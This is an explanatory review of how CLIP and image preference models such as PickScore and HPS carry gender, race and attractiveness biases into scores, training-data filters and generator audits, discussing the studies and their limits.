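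Keeping the text the same is not enough for comparisons between regions, because CLIP may still favour one region's version of an object. Real photographs can serve as a control. Suppose a study compares pictures of stoves with the text "a stove" and gets these invented averages:

| | Europe | Africa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Real photographs, all showing a stove | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

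The generator can't have caused the gap of 0.03 between the real photographs. If CLIP has the same offset for generated pictures, that offset explains 0.03 of their 0.04 gap, and only the other 0.01 could come from worse pictures. The photographs need to be similar in object size and clarity, since these also affect the score.

However, the offset may differ between real and generated pictures, as the thresholds did in the 2024 study by Hall and colleagues. People from each region should therefore also mark which generated pictures really show a stove. If the African pictures still score lower among those that pass this check, and are otherwise similar in quality, the metric is scoring them too low. If the gap disappears, the generator was leaving out the stoves.

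## Do preference models for generated images carry the same biases?

Preference models share some of CLIP's biases. They link occupations with women or men, and some appear to score pictures of White people higher. Most of the models tested also give higher scores to attractive faces. CLIP shows no clear sign of this, so training on people's choices can add new biases.

### How CLIP becomes a preference model

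People judge a generated picture by how good it looks as well as by how well it fits the prompt. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built PickScore to predict which of two pictures people would prefer. Users of a web app typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. PickScore's training data contained 583,747 such comparisons from 4,375 users.

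PickScore starts from a large CLIP model and keeps its two encoders. The score of picture y for prompt x is

s(x, y) = T × cos(x, y),

where T is a scaling factor from CLIP's training. One training step works as follows.

1. Compute the scores of both pictures in a pair, s₁ and s₂.
2. Turn them into a predicted probability that the user chose the first picture, exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).
3. Compute a loss that is low when the chosen picture had a high probability. For a tie, the loss is lowest when both have 50%.
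4. Adjust both encoders slightly so that the loss falls.

Suppose the cosines are 0.22 and 0.21 and T is 100. The scores are then 22 and 21, so the model predicts that the user will choose the first picture with probability 0.73. If the user chose it, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the user chose the other picture, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training will raise that picture's score relative to the first.

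A preference model's training loss depends on which picture the user chose, but not on why. If users tend to choose attractive faces, the loss will fall when the model scores such faces higher, even for prompts that don't mention attractiveness.

PickScore predicted 70.5% of people's choices on new prompts, compared with 60.8% for the CLIP model it started from and 56.8% for guessing, with partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it sometimes chose a better-looking picture over one that followed the prompt more closely. The extra training took less than an hour on eight processors, so CLIP's own associations could easily have survived it.

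### Which models start from CLIP

A preference model can inherit a bias from CLIP's weights only if its training started from them. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) lists PickScore and HPSv2 as fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP architecture, ViT-H/14. The first HPS, from *Human Preference Score* (2023), used a smaller CLIP architecture. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) state in *From Preferences to Prejudice* that HPSv2.1 also started from CLIP.

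MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), scores several aspects of a picture separately. For each aspect, it compares parts of the picture with the relevant words in the prompt, so it probably builds on CLIP too. *HPSv3* (2025) replaced CLIP with a larger vision-language model.

*ImageReward* (2023) describes a model that started from BLIP, which is not a version of CLIP. But BLIP also learned by matching images and texts, according to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), so it could have picked up similar biases independently. VQAScore combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model, as *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) explains. Its developers trained it to answer questions about pictures, not to predict preferences.

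| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | Choices by users of a web app |
| HPS, HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | CLIP | People's choices and rankings |
| MPS | Probably CLIP | Preferences on several aspects |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model | Preferences among real and generated pictures |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 compared pairs |
| VQAScore | CLIP's image encoder and a language model | Questions and answers about pictures |

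### Scores for matched pictures of different people

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested CLIP, PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and VQAScore on three collections of counterfactual images. One, CausalFace, has faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. The other two show people in occupations or everyday settings. The researchers scored the pictures against texts such as "A photo of a competent person" or "A photo of a nurse", and fitted a regression for each text:

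score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error.

The scores were rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If women's pictures score 0.4 standard deviations below men's for "a photo of a carpenter", the gender difference is −0.4. The coefficient β₃ shows whether that difference varies by race. As with the effect size in association tests, rescaling hides the size of the gap in the original units.

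On average across the models, 27.4 of the 30 texts with the largest gender differences named occupations, though this would be less striking if most of the texts were about occupations. The differences also tracked US employment statistics. The models generally scored women's faces higher for jobs held mostly by women, and men's faces higher for jobs held mostly by men. However, men's faces still scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher for any mostly male ones.

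A face alone doesn't show a person's job, so a model can only guess it from appearance. Letting that guess affect a quality score is an error, since a picture of a male nurse is no worse than one of a female nurse. The score differences were smaller for pictures that showed a uniform or workplace, probably because these gave the models something relevant to score.

The pattern matches US employment, but the models could have learned it from web captions or generated pictures, which contain similar imbalances. CLIP and VQAScore show the pattern without any training on preferences, so web data alone could have produced it.

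To compare races, the researchers ranked the matched pictures by score and averaged the ranks. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, with White men above White women. This held even for negative words such as "dishonest", so part of the score seems to depend on the picture alone. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive words and below them for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype than a general preference. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

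These rankings show the order but not the size of the gaps. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention that the matched pictures differ in earrings, facial hair and small background details as well as in race and gender. If the image generators drew White faces more convincingly, part of the higher score would be fair.

### Changing a picture to raise its score

Developers also use preference models to improve pictures, and this can turn a small difference in scores into a visible change. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this with ReNO, a method that leaves the image generator alone and adjusts the random noise it starts from. Each step moves the noise ε a little in the direction that raises the score:

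new ε = ε + η × gradient of [K(ε) + λ × score of the resulting picture].

Here η is the step size, K discourages unsuitable noise, and λ sets the weight of the score. A negative λ lowers the score instead.

The test of race and gender covered 15 occupations and three generators. For each combination of race, gender and occupation, the researchers searched for noise that produced a matching person, such as a Black female doctor, from a prompt that specified only the occupation. They then ran ReNO for 100 steps and classified the person's race and gender before and after. Optimizing for a neutral score should improve the image without changing either.

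On average, 89.2% of the non-White people became White-presenting under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP. White people almost always stayed White. More than 39% of women became men under ImageReward, and more than 26% under CLIP.

One alternative explanation is that the generators were returning to their usual output. They tend to draw White people for neutral prompts, which is why the researchers had to search for suitable noise, and almost any disturbance might undo the effect of that noise. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White people mostly kept their perceived race. The direction of the change therefore depends on the score, although the generators' tendency to draw White people may have made the change larger.

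The three percentages are also a poor measure of how biased each model is. By default, ReNO weights HPS by 5, ImageReward by 1 and CLIP by 0.01, and the scores have different scales. HPS may have changed more people partly because it changed the pictures more.

CLIP also helped to measure the result. The researchers averaged CLIP embeddings of real portraits for each combination of race and gender, then assigned each generated person to the closest average. They used a different CLIP model to find the starting noise. Changes in lighting or style could move a picture closer to the White portraits without changing the person, and CLIP's errors in classifying race and gender could affect the counts. The paper's example pictures show visible changes in race, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the possibility makes the 89.2% figure less certain.

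### Sexualised pictures of women

In a separate test, the prompts named a gender and often a race and an activity, such as "riding a bike" or "holding a book". Abdel Magid and colleagues measured sexualisation in two ways. A classifier flagged pictures that were not safe for work, and a second program calculated

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair),

with each part measured by its area in the picture.

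PickScore increased both the share of flagged pictures and skin exposure more than any other score tested. The share of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. With one generator, PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by 25 points.

A classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, but skin exposure, which was measured without relying on the classifier's judgement, also rose more for women. The most likely source of the bias is the Pick-a-Pic data. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made sexual content and filtered prompts, but acknowledge that some sexual prompts and pictures remained. If users who asked for pictures of women often chose the more revealing picture, PickScore would have learned to give such pictures higher scores. Nobody has checked this by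 removing those comparisons and retraining the model.

### Do people rate attractive faces as better pictures?

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, looked for a bias in the ratings themselves. They analysed answers from 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. One group ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, both groups rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

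To separate attractiveness from the flaws of generated faces, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. People tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, whether they were asked to rank by quality (p = 0.0018) or by their own preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for preference (p = 0.028), so the wording of the instructions affects the rankings.

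This is good evidence that the bias exists, but the p-values don't measure its size. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their earlier choices. Real photographs can also differ in quality. None in the study was labeled "blurry", but a flattering portrait may have better lighting, and people could reasonably call it a better picture.

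Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard. Sites such as LMArena show people pictures from two generators and use their choices to calculate chess-style Elo ratings. The researchers treated real and generated faces as two competitors and picked one of each from every set. In the main simulation, they picked the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated one.

| Faces compared | Mean attractiveness, real | Mean attractiveness, generated | Elo lead |
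|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | 34.1 | 67.9 | Generated faces, by 124 |
| More attractive real, less attractive generated | 63.5 | 53.7 | Real faces, by 12 |

An Elo lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 124-point lead therefore means winning about 67% of comparisons, and a 12-point lead about 52%.

The simulation shows that raters can prefer generated faces to real photographs when the difference in attractiveness is large enough, but not how often this decides a ranking. The researchers picked faces that differed by an average of 34 points in attractiveness, and images from two competing generators would usually differ much less. Real leaderboards also include many pictures without faces. The 124 points are therefore not an estimate of the error in any real leaderboard.

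### Attractiveness in the models' scores

To find out whether preference models have the same bias, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 celebrity portraits. They changed 40 attributes, such as "young", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive", one at a time and at four strengths each. This gave 16,000 pictures, which they scored against the text "a photo of a face". They calculated the correlation between the strength of each edit and the score.

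| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | Not among the top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

The CLIP row is the most informative because CLIP was not trained on preferences. Its five strongest correlations were with heavy makeup, bushy eyebrows, lipstick, looking male and wearing a necklace, and all five favoured masculine features. This fits the finding that raising CLIP's score turned some women in the images into men. PickScore's correlation with lipstick has the opposite sign (0.51, compared with −0.31 for CLIP), so PickScore did not simply inherit that bias from CLIP.

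The control doesn't prove that CLIP is completely neutral about attractiveness. The weakest of its top five correlations was −0.27, so a weaker correlation with "attractive" could be missing from the list. The CLIP model in the test may also differ from the one PickScore started from. But HPSv3 started from another kind of model and still shows the bias, so CLIP's weights are an unlikely source. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which uses CLIP's embeddings but wasn't trained on such comparisons, didn't have "attractive" among its top five correlations either.

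Edits meant to make faces more attractive may also have made them younger or the pictures cleaner, so Mannering and colleagues tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in both, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores (0.35² = 0.12). The bias is therefore present in unedited photographs too, but it is weaker than it appeared in the edited ones.

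The bias can still override a prompt. The researchers asked three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For one generator, PixArt-α, the faces' average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as measured by a separate model trained on human labels. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, although the pictures now contradicted the prompt.

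### What the preference data contain

Cai and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias from people's choices to preference models and then to generated videos. They searched Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, the training data for HPSv2, for pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same activity. HPDv2 annotators chose the image of the man more often for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic users chose the image of the woman more often for 11 of 18.

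These counts are weak evidence of a general preference. If each activity were equally likely to favour either gender, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

The paper also reports a strong preference for White people, who made up 43% of the people in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But these percentages measure how common White people are in the data, not how often raters chose images of them over images of other people. Generators that often draw White people would produce the same result even if raters were impartial.

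Cai and colleagues then generated pictures of women and men doing 42 activities and scored them against texts that didn't mention gender. The table shows the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations.

| Model | Men minus women |
|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 |
| PickScore | −0.12 |

HPSv2.0, the original HPSv2, scored men much higher, while CLIP scored women very slightly higher. Training on HPDv2 must have caused most of that change. The differences between CLIP and HPSv2.1 (p = 0.62) and between CLIP and PickScore (p = 0.41) could be due to chance.

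The results for race conflict with those of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Here, HPSv2.0 scored White people lower than other groups, and lower relative to those groups than CLIP did. The two studies used different pictures and texts, and may have used different releases of HPSv2. Until someone tests the same release on both sets of pictures, it will remain unclear whether HPS generally prefers White people or does so only in certain pictures.

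### From preference models to videos

Cai and colleagues next fine-tuned one video generator with each preference model and counted the men and women in its videos. Before fine-tuning, about 90% were men. The share rose to 96% with HPSv2.0 and fell to 61% with HPSv2.1 and 69% with PickScore. Each shift was in the direction of the model's scoring bias, but the sizes of the shifts did not match the sizes of the biases. HPSv2.1 scored women only 0.10 standard deviations higher than men, yet fine-tuning with it removed most of the imbalance. Small differences in scores may build up over many training steps, so testing the scores alone can underestimate the effect on a generator.

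Mannering and colleagues found a shift in a similar direction with HPSv2.1. When they used ReNO to raise its score for 300 generated faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

The reported changes in race are misleading. The paper's figure for the excess of White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37 after tuning with HPSv2.0 and to 0.43 with HPSv2.1, but these numbers seem to measure the excess over an even split between only the groups that appeared in the videos. Four groups appeared before tuning and two afterwards, so the even split rose from 25% to 50%. Adding the even split back gives a White share of 89% before tuning, 87% with HPSv2.0 and 93% with HPSv2.1. The White share therefore barely changed, but two of the smaller groups disappeared.

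### CLIP, the raters or the pictures?

Cai and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of which picture is preferred. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each with one picture of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one version of the data, the picture of the man was always preferred, and in the other, the picture of the woman was. They trained a preference model on each version, starting from CLIP and adding the same HPDv2 pairs both times.

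The gap between men and women went from −0.07 in CLIP to +1.53 with the first version and −0.74 with the second. Both versions used the same pictures and starting model, so only the choices can explain the difference. This shows that choices can override CLIP's bias, but it doesn't show that they usually do, because real raters are far less consistent.

The three sources seem to contribute differently to each bias. CLIP's pretraining is the most likely source of the occupation bias, since CLIP has that bias before anyone rates a picture. The later training clearly matters more for HPSv2.0's preference for men. Racial bias is harder to explain. ImageReward showed a bias similar to that of HPS without using CLIP's weights, but both ImageReward and HPSv2 use prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. Similar prompts and pictures could have given both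 models the same bias.

The raters may have contributed too, but little is known about them. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) describes a team of 57, of whom 50 labelled pictures and 7 checked the work. Most were under 35, and 32 were women. The paper doesn't give their ethnicity or country. Only one person ranked each set of four training pictures, so we can't tell from the data how often another person would have ranked them differently.

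The raters are a likely source of the attractiveness bias, because people favoured attractive faces even among real photographs. ImageReward's weaker bias fits this explanation, since its annotators were told to consider fidelity, fit with the text and harmlessness rather than personal taste. But ImageReward also started from a different model and was trained on different pictures, so the instructions may not be the reason.

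A preference model could also learn to favor attractive faces from raters who judged only image quality. Early generators often drew distorted faces, which are both worse pictures and less attractive, so a model trained on raters' rejections of them could learn to score attractive faces higher. To separate this explanation from rater bias, researchers would need to train one model on choices between faces of equal technical quality and another on ordinary pairs, then compare how strongly attractiveness affects each model's scores.

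## What is lost when CLIP scores decide which images are used for training?

Training only on the image-text pairs from the web that CLIP scores highly makes the next model more accurate on standard tests. But this filter removes about four-fifths of the pairs whose text isn't in English, and it removes pictures of women slightly more often than pictures of men. It is less clear whether filtering also increases the next model's social biases, because the main studies did not compare these biases in models trained with and without the filter.

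### How the filter works

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe the procedure behind LAION and DataComp.

1. Collect images from a public copy of the web, each with its alt-text, the description a web page supplies in case the image can't be shown.
2. Remove unusable items, such as duplicates or very short texts. The exact rules differ between the datasets.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each image and its text with OpenAI's CLIP, and keep the pair only if the result is above a cut-off.
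4. Train a new model on the pairs that remain.

| Dataset | Version of OpenAI's CLIP | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 0.30 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | 0.28 |
| DataComp | ViT-L/14 | 0.243 |

The larger CLIP version gives lower scores, which makes DataComp's cut-off look more lenient than it is. The cut-off keeps the top 30% of DataComp's pool. With ViT-B/32, keeping that share would take a cut-off of 0.281, and a cut-off of 0.30 would keep only the top 20%.

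### The gain in accuracy

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) tested how filtering training data affects the resulting model. They collected 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, called CommonPool, and trained the same CLIP architecture on different selections from it. Every training run used 12.8 billion examples in total, so runs on smaller selections repeated each pair more often.

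| Selection | Pairs kept, billions | Accuracy on ImageNet, % | Average over 38 tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| LAION-2B's rules | 1.3 | 75.5 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, and similar to ImageNet's pictures | 1.4 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The CLIP filter alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 4.1 points while discarding 70% of the data. Much of what it discards is useless, such as a picture of a bicycle paired with the text "IMG_2187.jpg". The final selection, released as DataComp-1B, favours pictures that resemble ImageNet's, so models trained on it achieve high ImageNet accuracy partly because of how the researchers chose the data.

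The gain also depends on how long the model trains. With a pool of 12.8 million pairs, filtering by CLIP score raised ImageNet accuracy from 2.5% to 5.1%. When training lasted ten times as long, the unfiltered pool gave better accuracy, at 10.2% against 8.8% for the filtered pool. Some of the discarded pairs were evidently useful with longer training.

Average accuracy can also rise while the gap between groups grows. Gadre and colleagues tested their models on Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from homes around the world. The more accurate models had a larger gap between their average accuracy and their accuracy for the poorest households.

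### Who and what the filter removes

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool and compared the share of each kind of pair that it kept, called the pass rate. The table gives their figures and three more calculated from them, one for other languages and one for each of the two groups of faces.

| Kind of pair | Pass rate, % |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30 |
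| Text in English | 48 |
| Text in other languages | about 20 |
| Text with "woman" or "women" | 61 |
| Picture with one face, labelled male | about 29 |
| Picture with one face, labelled female | about 25 |

Among broad groups, pass rates differ most by language. English made up 35.5% of the texts before filtering and would make up about 57% afterwards, although the filter has no explicit rule about language. Spanish, Dutch and French were among the languages with the next highest pass rates. Websites from Western countries also had higher pass rates than others. This regional gap was smaller among English texts alone, where some non-Western countries had high pass rates, so language explains only part of it.

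Amazon's face-recognition software labeled gender in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Women and girls appeared in 41% of these pictures before filtering and 38% afterwards. Among children and teenagers, pictures of girls were more common than pictures of boys and passed the filter more often. Above the age of 20, pictures of men were more common and passed more often, and pictures of older women had especially low pass rates.

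The high pass rate for texts containing "woman" is consistent with this because it covers a different set of pairs. Those texts are nearly all in English, and many probably describe what the picture shows, which raises their CLIP scores. Most web pictures of women come with other text, such as a name or a product.

Captions containing words for LGBTQ+ people, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender", passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues show this in a chart without exact figures. They compare this result with filters for offensive text, which also remove such words disproportionately, but CLIP was never trained to detect offensive text. The cause may be that these words often refer to something the picture doesn't show, though the study did not test this.

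Hong and colleagues argue that the filter tends to remove more from groups that are already rare, which they call exclusion amplification. The evidence supports this for languages and, more weakly, for gender, but not for race. White people made up 66.8% of the faces in the race analysis, but pictures of Black people had the highest pass rate, followed by those of Latino, White and Asian people. The researchers assigned race by comparing CLIP embeddings with those of labelled portraits, so CLIP's errors may affect this order.

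Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category of website, and well-known American and British news sites also had high rates. The filter is a poor safeguard against pornography and violence. Of roughly 400,000 pairs whose websites the researchers could categorise, 4,104 came from sites with such content, and 25% of these passed, close to the average for all pairs. The filter did remove 200 of the 211 sexually explicit texts the researchers found among them.

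These pass rates measure the filter's effect on the data, but they don't show how much of that effect comes from bias in CLIP scores. A stock photo site has a commercial reason to describe its pictures accurately, while a family blog may not describe them at all. If one group appears more often on carefully captioned sites, even an unbiased filter would keep a larger share of that group's pictures. To isolate the bias, researchers could ask people to identify the pairs in which the text correctly describes the picture, then compare pass rates among only those pairs.

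### Crime-related labels in DataComp's models

Gadre and colleagues tested their best filtered model on FairFace portraits, using the 2021 audit's descriptions of race and gender and its three crime-related labels. They also tested a model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs from CommonPool plus four other collections. The table gives the percentage of portraits to which each model assigned a crime-related label.

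| Race category | Best filtered model | Model with four added collections |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Latino | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Indian | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| East Asian | 8.6 | 30.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| Black | 4.4 | 18.4 |

In a separate test with labels such as "gorilla", both models gave almost no portraits a non-human label, unlike OpenAI's CLIP in 2021. But crime-related labels remained common, and adding more data raised their rate for five of the seven groups. This may not mean that the added collections are harmful in themselves, because the second model had also seen many more clear faces. The developers had blurred the faces in CommonPool but not in the other collections.

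Neither column shows the effect of the CLIP filter, since both models depend on it. Gadre and colleagues also trained a model on the whole unfiltered pool but do not report its crime-related labels.

### A filter for attractive pictures

A second kind of filter ignores the text and selects pictures by their predicted appeal. The best-known example is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which selected the data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. By choosing the training examples, it can influence what generated pictures look like, as a preference model can by steering the generator.

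Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the predictor and traced how it was made. It takes CLIP's embedding of a picture and passes it through linear layers to predict a rating from 1 to 10. If there is nothing but linear layers, the calculation reduces to

predicted rating = w · v + b,

where v is the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The predictor can therefore only reward or penalise directions that CLIP's embeddings already contain. The ratings it was trained on determine which directions it rewards.

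Those ratings came from three collections.

| Collection | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

In the second collection, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings. Most pictures in the second and third collections have only one rating, so one person's taste decides their value. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, chose the model by looking at its results and used his own taste to decide how to combine the collections.

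The three sets of ratings also measure different things. Contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, and themes with negative emotions tended to get lower ratings. The predictor's training data included the average ratings but not the themes, so it may treat a disturbing subject as a sign of a bad picture.

Taylor and colleagues first examined about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions that had scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of them, or 0.05%, reached 6.5, a cut-off that researchers often use for high-quality pictures. For each word, the audit computed the pointwise mutual information:

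PMI = log (share of captions with the word that reach 6.5 / share of all captions that reach 6.5).

A positive value means that a caption containing the word is more likely than average to pass. Words for women had the highest value, while those for men and LGBTQ+ people had negative values. Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to pass, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were less likely. The value for Latino people was −0.95, so captions mentioning them passed at 39% of the average rate if the logarithm is natural, or 52% if it is to base 2. Only 26 of these captions remained, compared with 15,706 mentioning "woman" or "women".

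The CLIP similarity filter and the aesthetic filter can favour different groups. Pictures of women passed the similarity filter less often than pictures of men, but captions about women passed the aesthetic filter more often. The aesthetic result may partly reflect what people photograph, since many of the highest-scoring pictures come from sites where photographers and artists show their work.

### How museum art scores

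The predictor also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. The table shows some of the museum's departments.

| Department | Median score | Pictures at 6.5 or above | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 | 6,685 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 | 37,709 |
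| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 | 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art, but the table supports a narrower conclusion because the departments hold different kinds of object. European sculpture and decorative arts had practically the same median score as the arts of Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest. The predictor clearly gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures than to photographs of objects. Testing for a preference between cultures would require comparing works of the same kind, such as Persian and European paintings of similar subjects.

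The bias toward realism is easier to establish, because it also appears among paintings. On WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art, 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of 762 pictures by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings did. This is consistent with the predictor having been trained mainly on photographs. But the researchers did not retrain it on other people's ratings, so the link between its biases and its raters is an inference.

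### Does the bias build up?

Filtering could create a feedback loop in which a biased CLIP model selects the data, a new model learns from that data, and developers use the new model to filter the next dataset. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| CLIP's scores differ between groups and kinds of picture | Measured |
| Its filter keeps some groups less often | Measured, but better captions may explain part of the difference |
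| The selected data change the next model | Tested by retraining for language and for writing in pictures; only a correlation for gender |
| CLIP filtering makes the next model more socially biased | Inferred |
| The next model then filters with a stronger bias | Inferred for social bias |

Even if every link holds, the bias need not grow with each round. A group's share of the filtered data is

share after = share before × group's pass rate / overall pass rate.

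Filtering lowers women's share of the one-face pictures from 41.3% to 37.9% (41.3% × 24.8 / 27.0), because 24.8% of the pictures of women pass, compared with 27.0% of all one-face pictures. If the next model filters the same web pictures with the same pass rates, women will again make up 37.9%, since it starts from the web and not from the filtered data. Their share will fall further only if the new model is more biased against them than the old one. For example, it would fall to 35% if the pass rates were 23% for women and 30% for men.

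Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION-2B responded more strongly to text in images than OpenAI's CLIP did, which is the best sign that a bias can grow in this way. The models' training data also differed in other ways, so the filter may not be the only cause. A direct test for social bias would be to train one model on CLIP-filtered pairs and another on a random selection of the same size, then audit both and use each as a filter.

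### Training on data from the whole web

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of removing other languages by training SigLIP models on English pairs only, on pairs from the whole web in their original languages, or on whole-web pairs with the other languages machine-translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion examples. The table compares English-only training with the translated version, in percent.

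| Test | English only | Whole web, translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 | −2.1 |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 59.3 | 54.0 | −5.3 |

The English-only model mistook Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower, while a model trained on the whole web recognised it. Without the English filter, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households on Dollar Street fell from 32.5 to 27.4 points. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would have chosen the English filter and missed these gains.

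A compromise was to train on the whole web first and use only English image-text pairs for the last sixth of training. Accuracy was then 45.9% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet. This kept over a third of the gain on landmarks with almost no loss on ImageNet.

Despite its title, the paper by Pouget and colleagues argues only against English filters. In one test, they also applied a similarity filter, based on a model trained on worldwide data, that removed about 60% of the pairs. The whole-web model still did better on landmarks and household objects, but both models used the filter, so the comparison can't show whether dropping the filter would help. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) addresses that question more directly, warning that quality filters such as CLIP may reduce cultural diversity even in very large datasets. It also found that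 with 100 billion examples, results levelled off on many Western-centred tests but kept improving on tests of cultural diversity.

A newer approach selects image-text pairs without using scores from an older CLIP model. In *Meta CLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP from scratch on worldwide data. According to their *MetaCLIP 2* slides, they built word lists for 329 languages from sources such as Wikipedia, matched each text against the list for its language, and balanced the results so that common subjects would not dominate. The resulting dataset has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English.

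This removes one route by which an old model's bias can reach a new one, but it does not remove the biases of the web itself. Pouget and colleagues did not study whether more varied data reduce social stereotypes. According to the slides, adding non-English data made English results worse for models up to the size of ViT-L/14, and only the larger ViT-H/14 avoided this. The original CLIPScore uses the much smaller ViT-B/32, so replacing its encoder with one of the same size trained on worldwide data could make English scores less accurate.

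## Can CLIP measure the bias of an image generator?

CLIP recognises gender well enough to detect when a generator draws far more men than women, but it is too inaccurate to measure small differences between generators. Its race labels are much less reliable than its gender labels.

### How an audit works

Most audits of image generators follow the same four steps.

1. Write prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "a photo of a doctor".
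2. Generate many pictures for each prompt.
3. Have a classifier label the person in each picture. With CLIP, this is zero-shot classification with texts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female".
4. Compare each group's share with a target.

The target is usually an equal share for each group, but it can also be a real-world statistic. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, cite a Bloomberg investigation in which women made up about 3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges. That is about 47 percentage points below an equal share and about 31 points below women's actual share of US judges, which is 34%.

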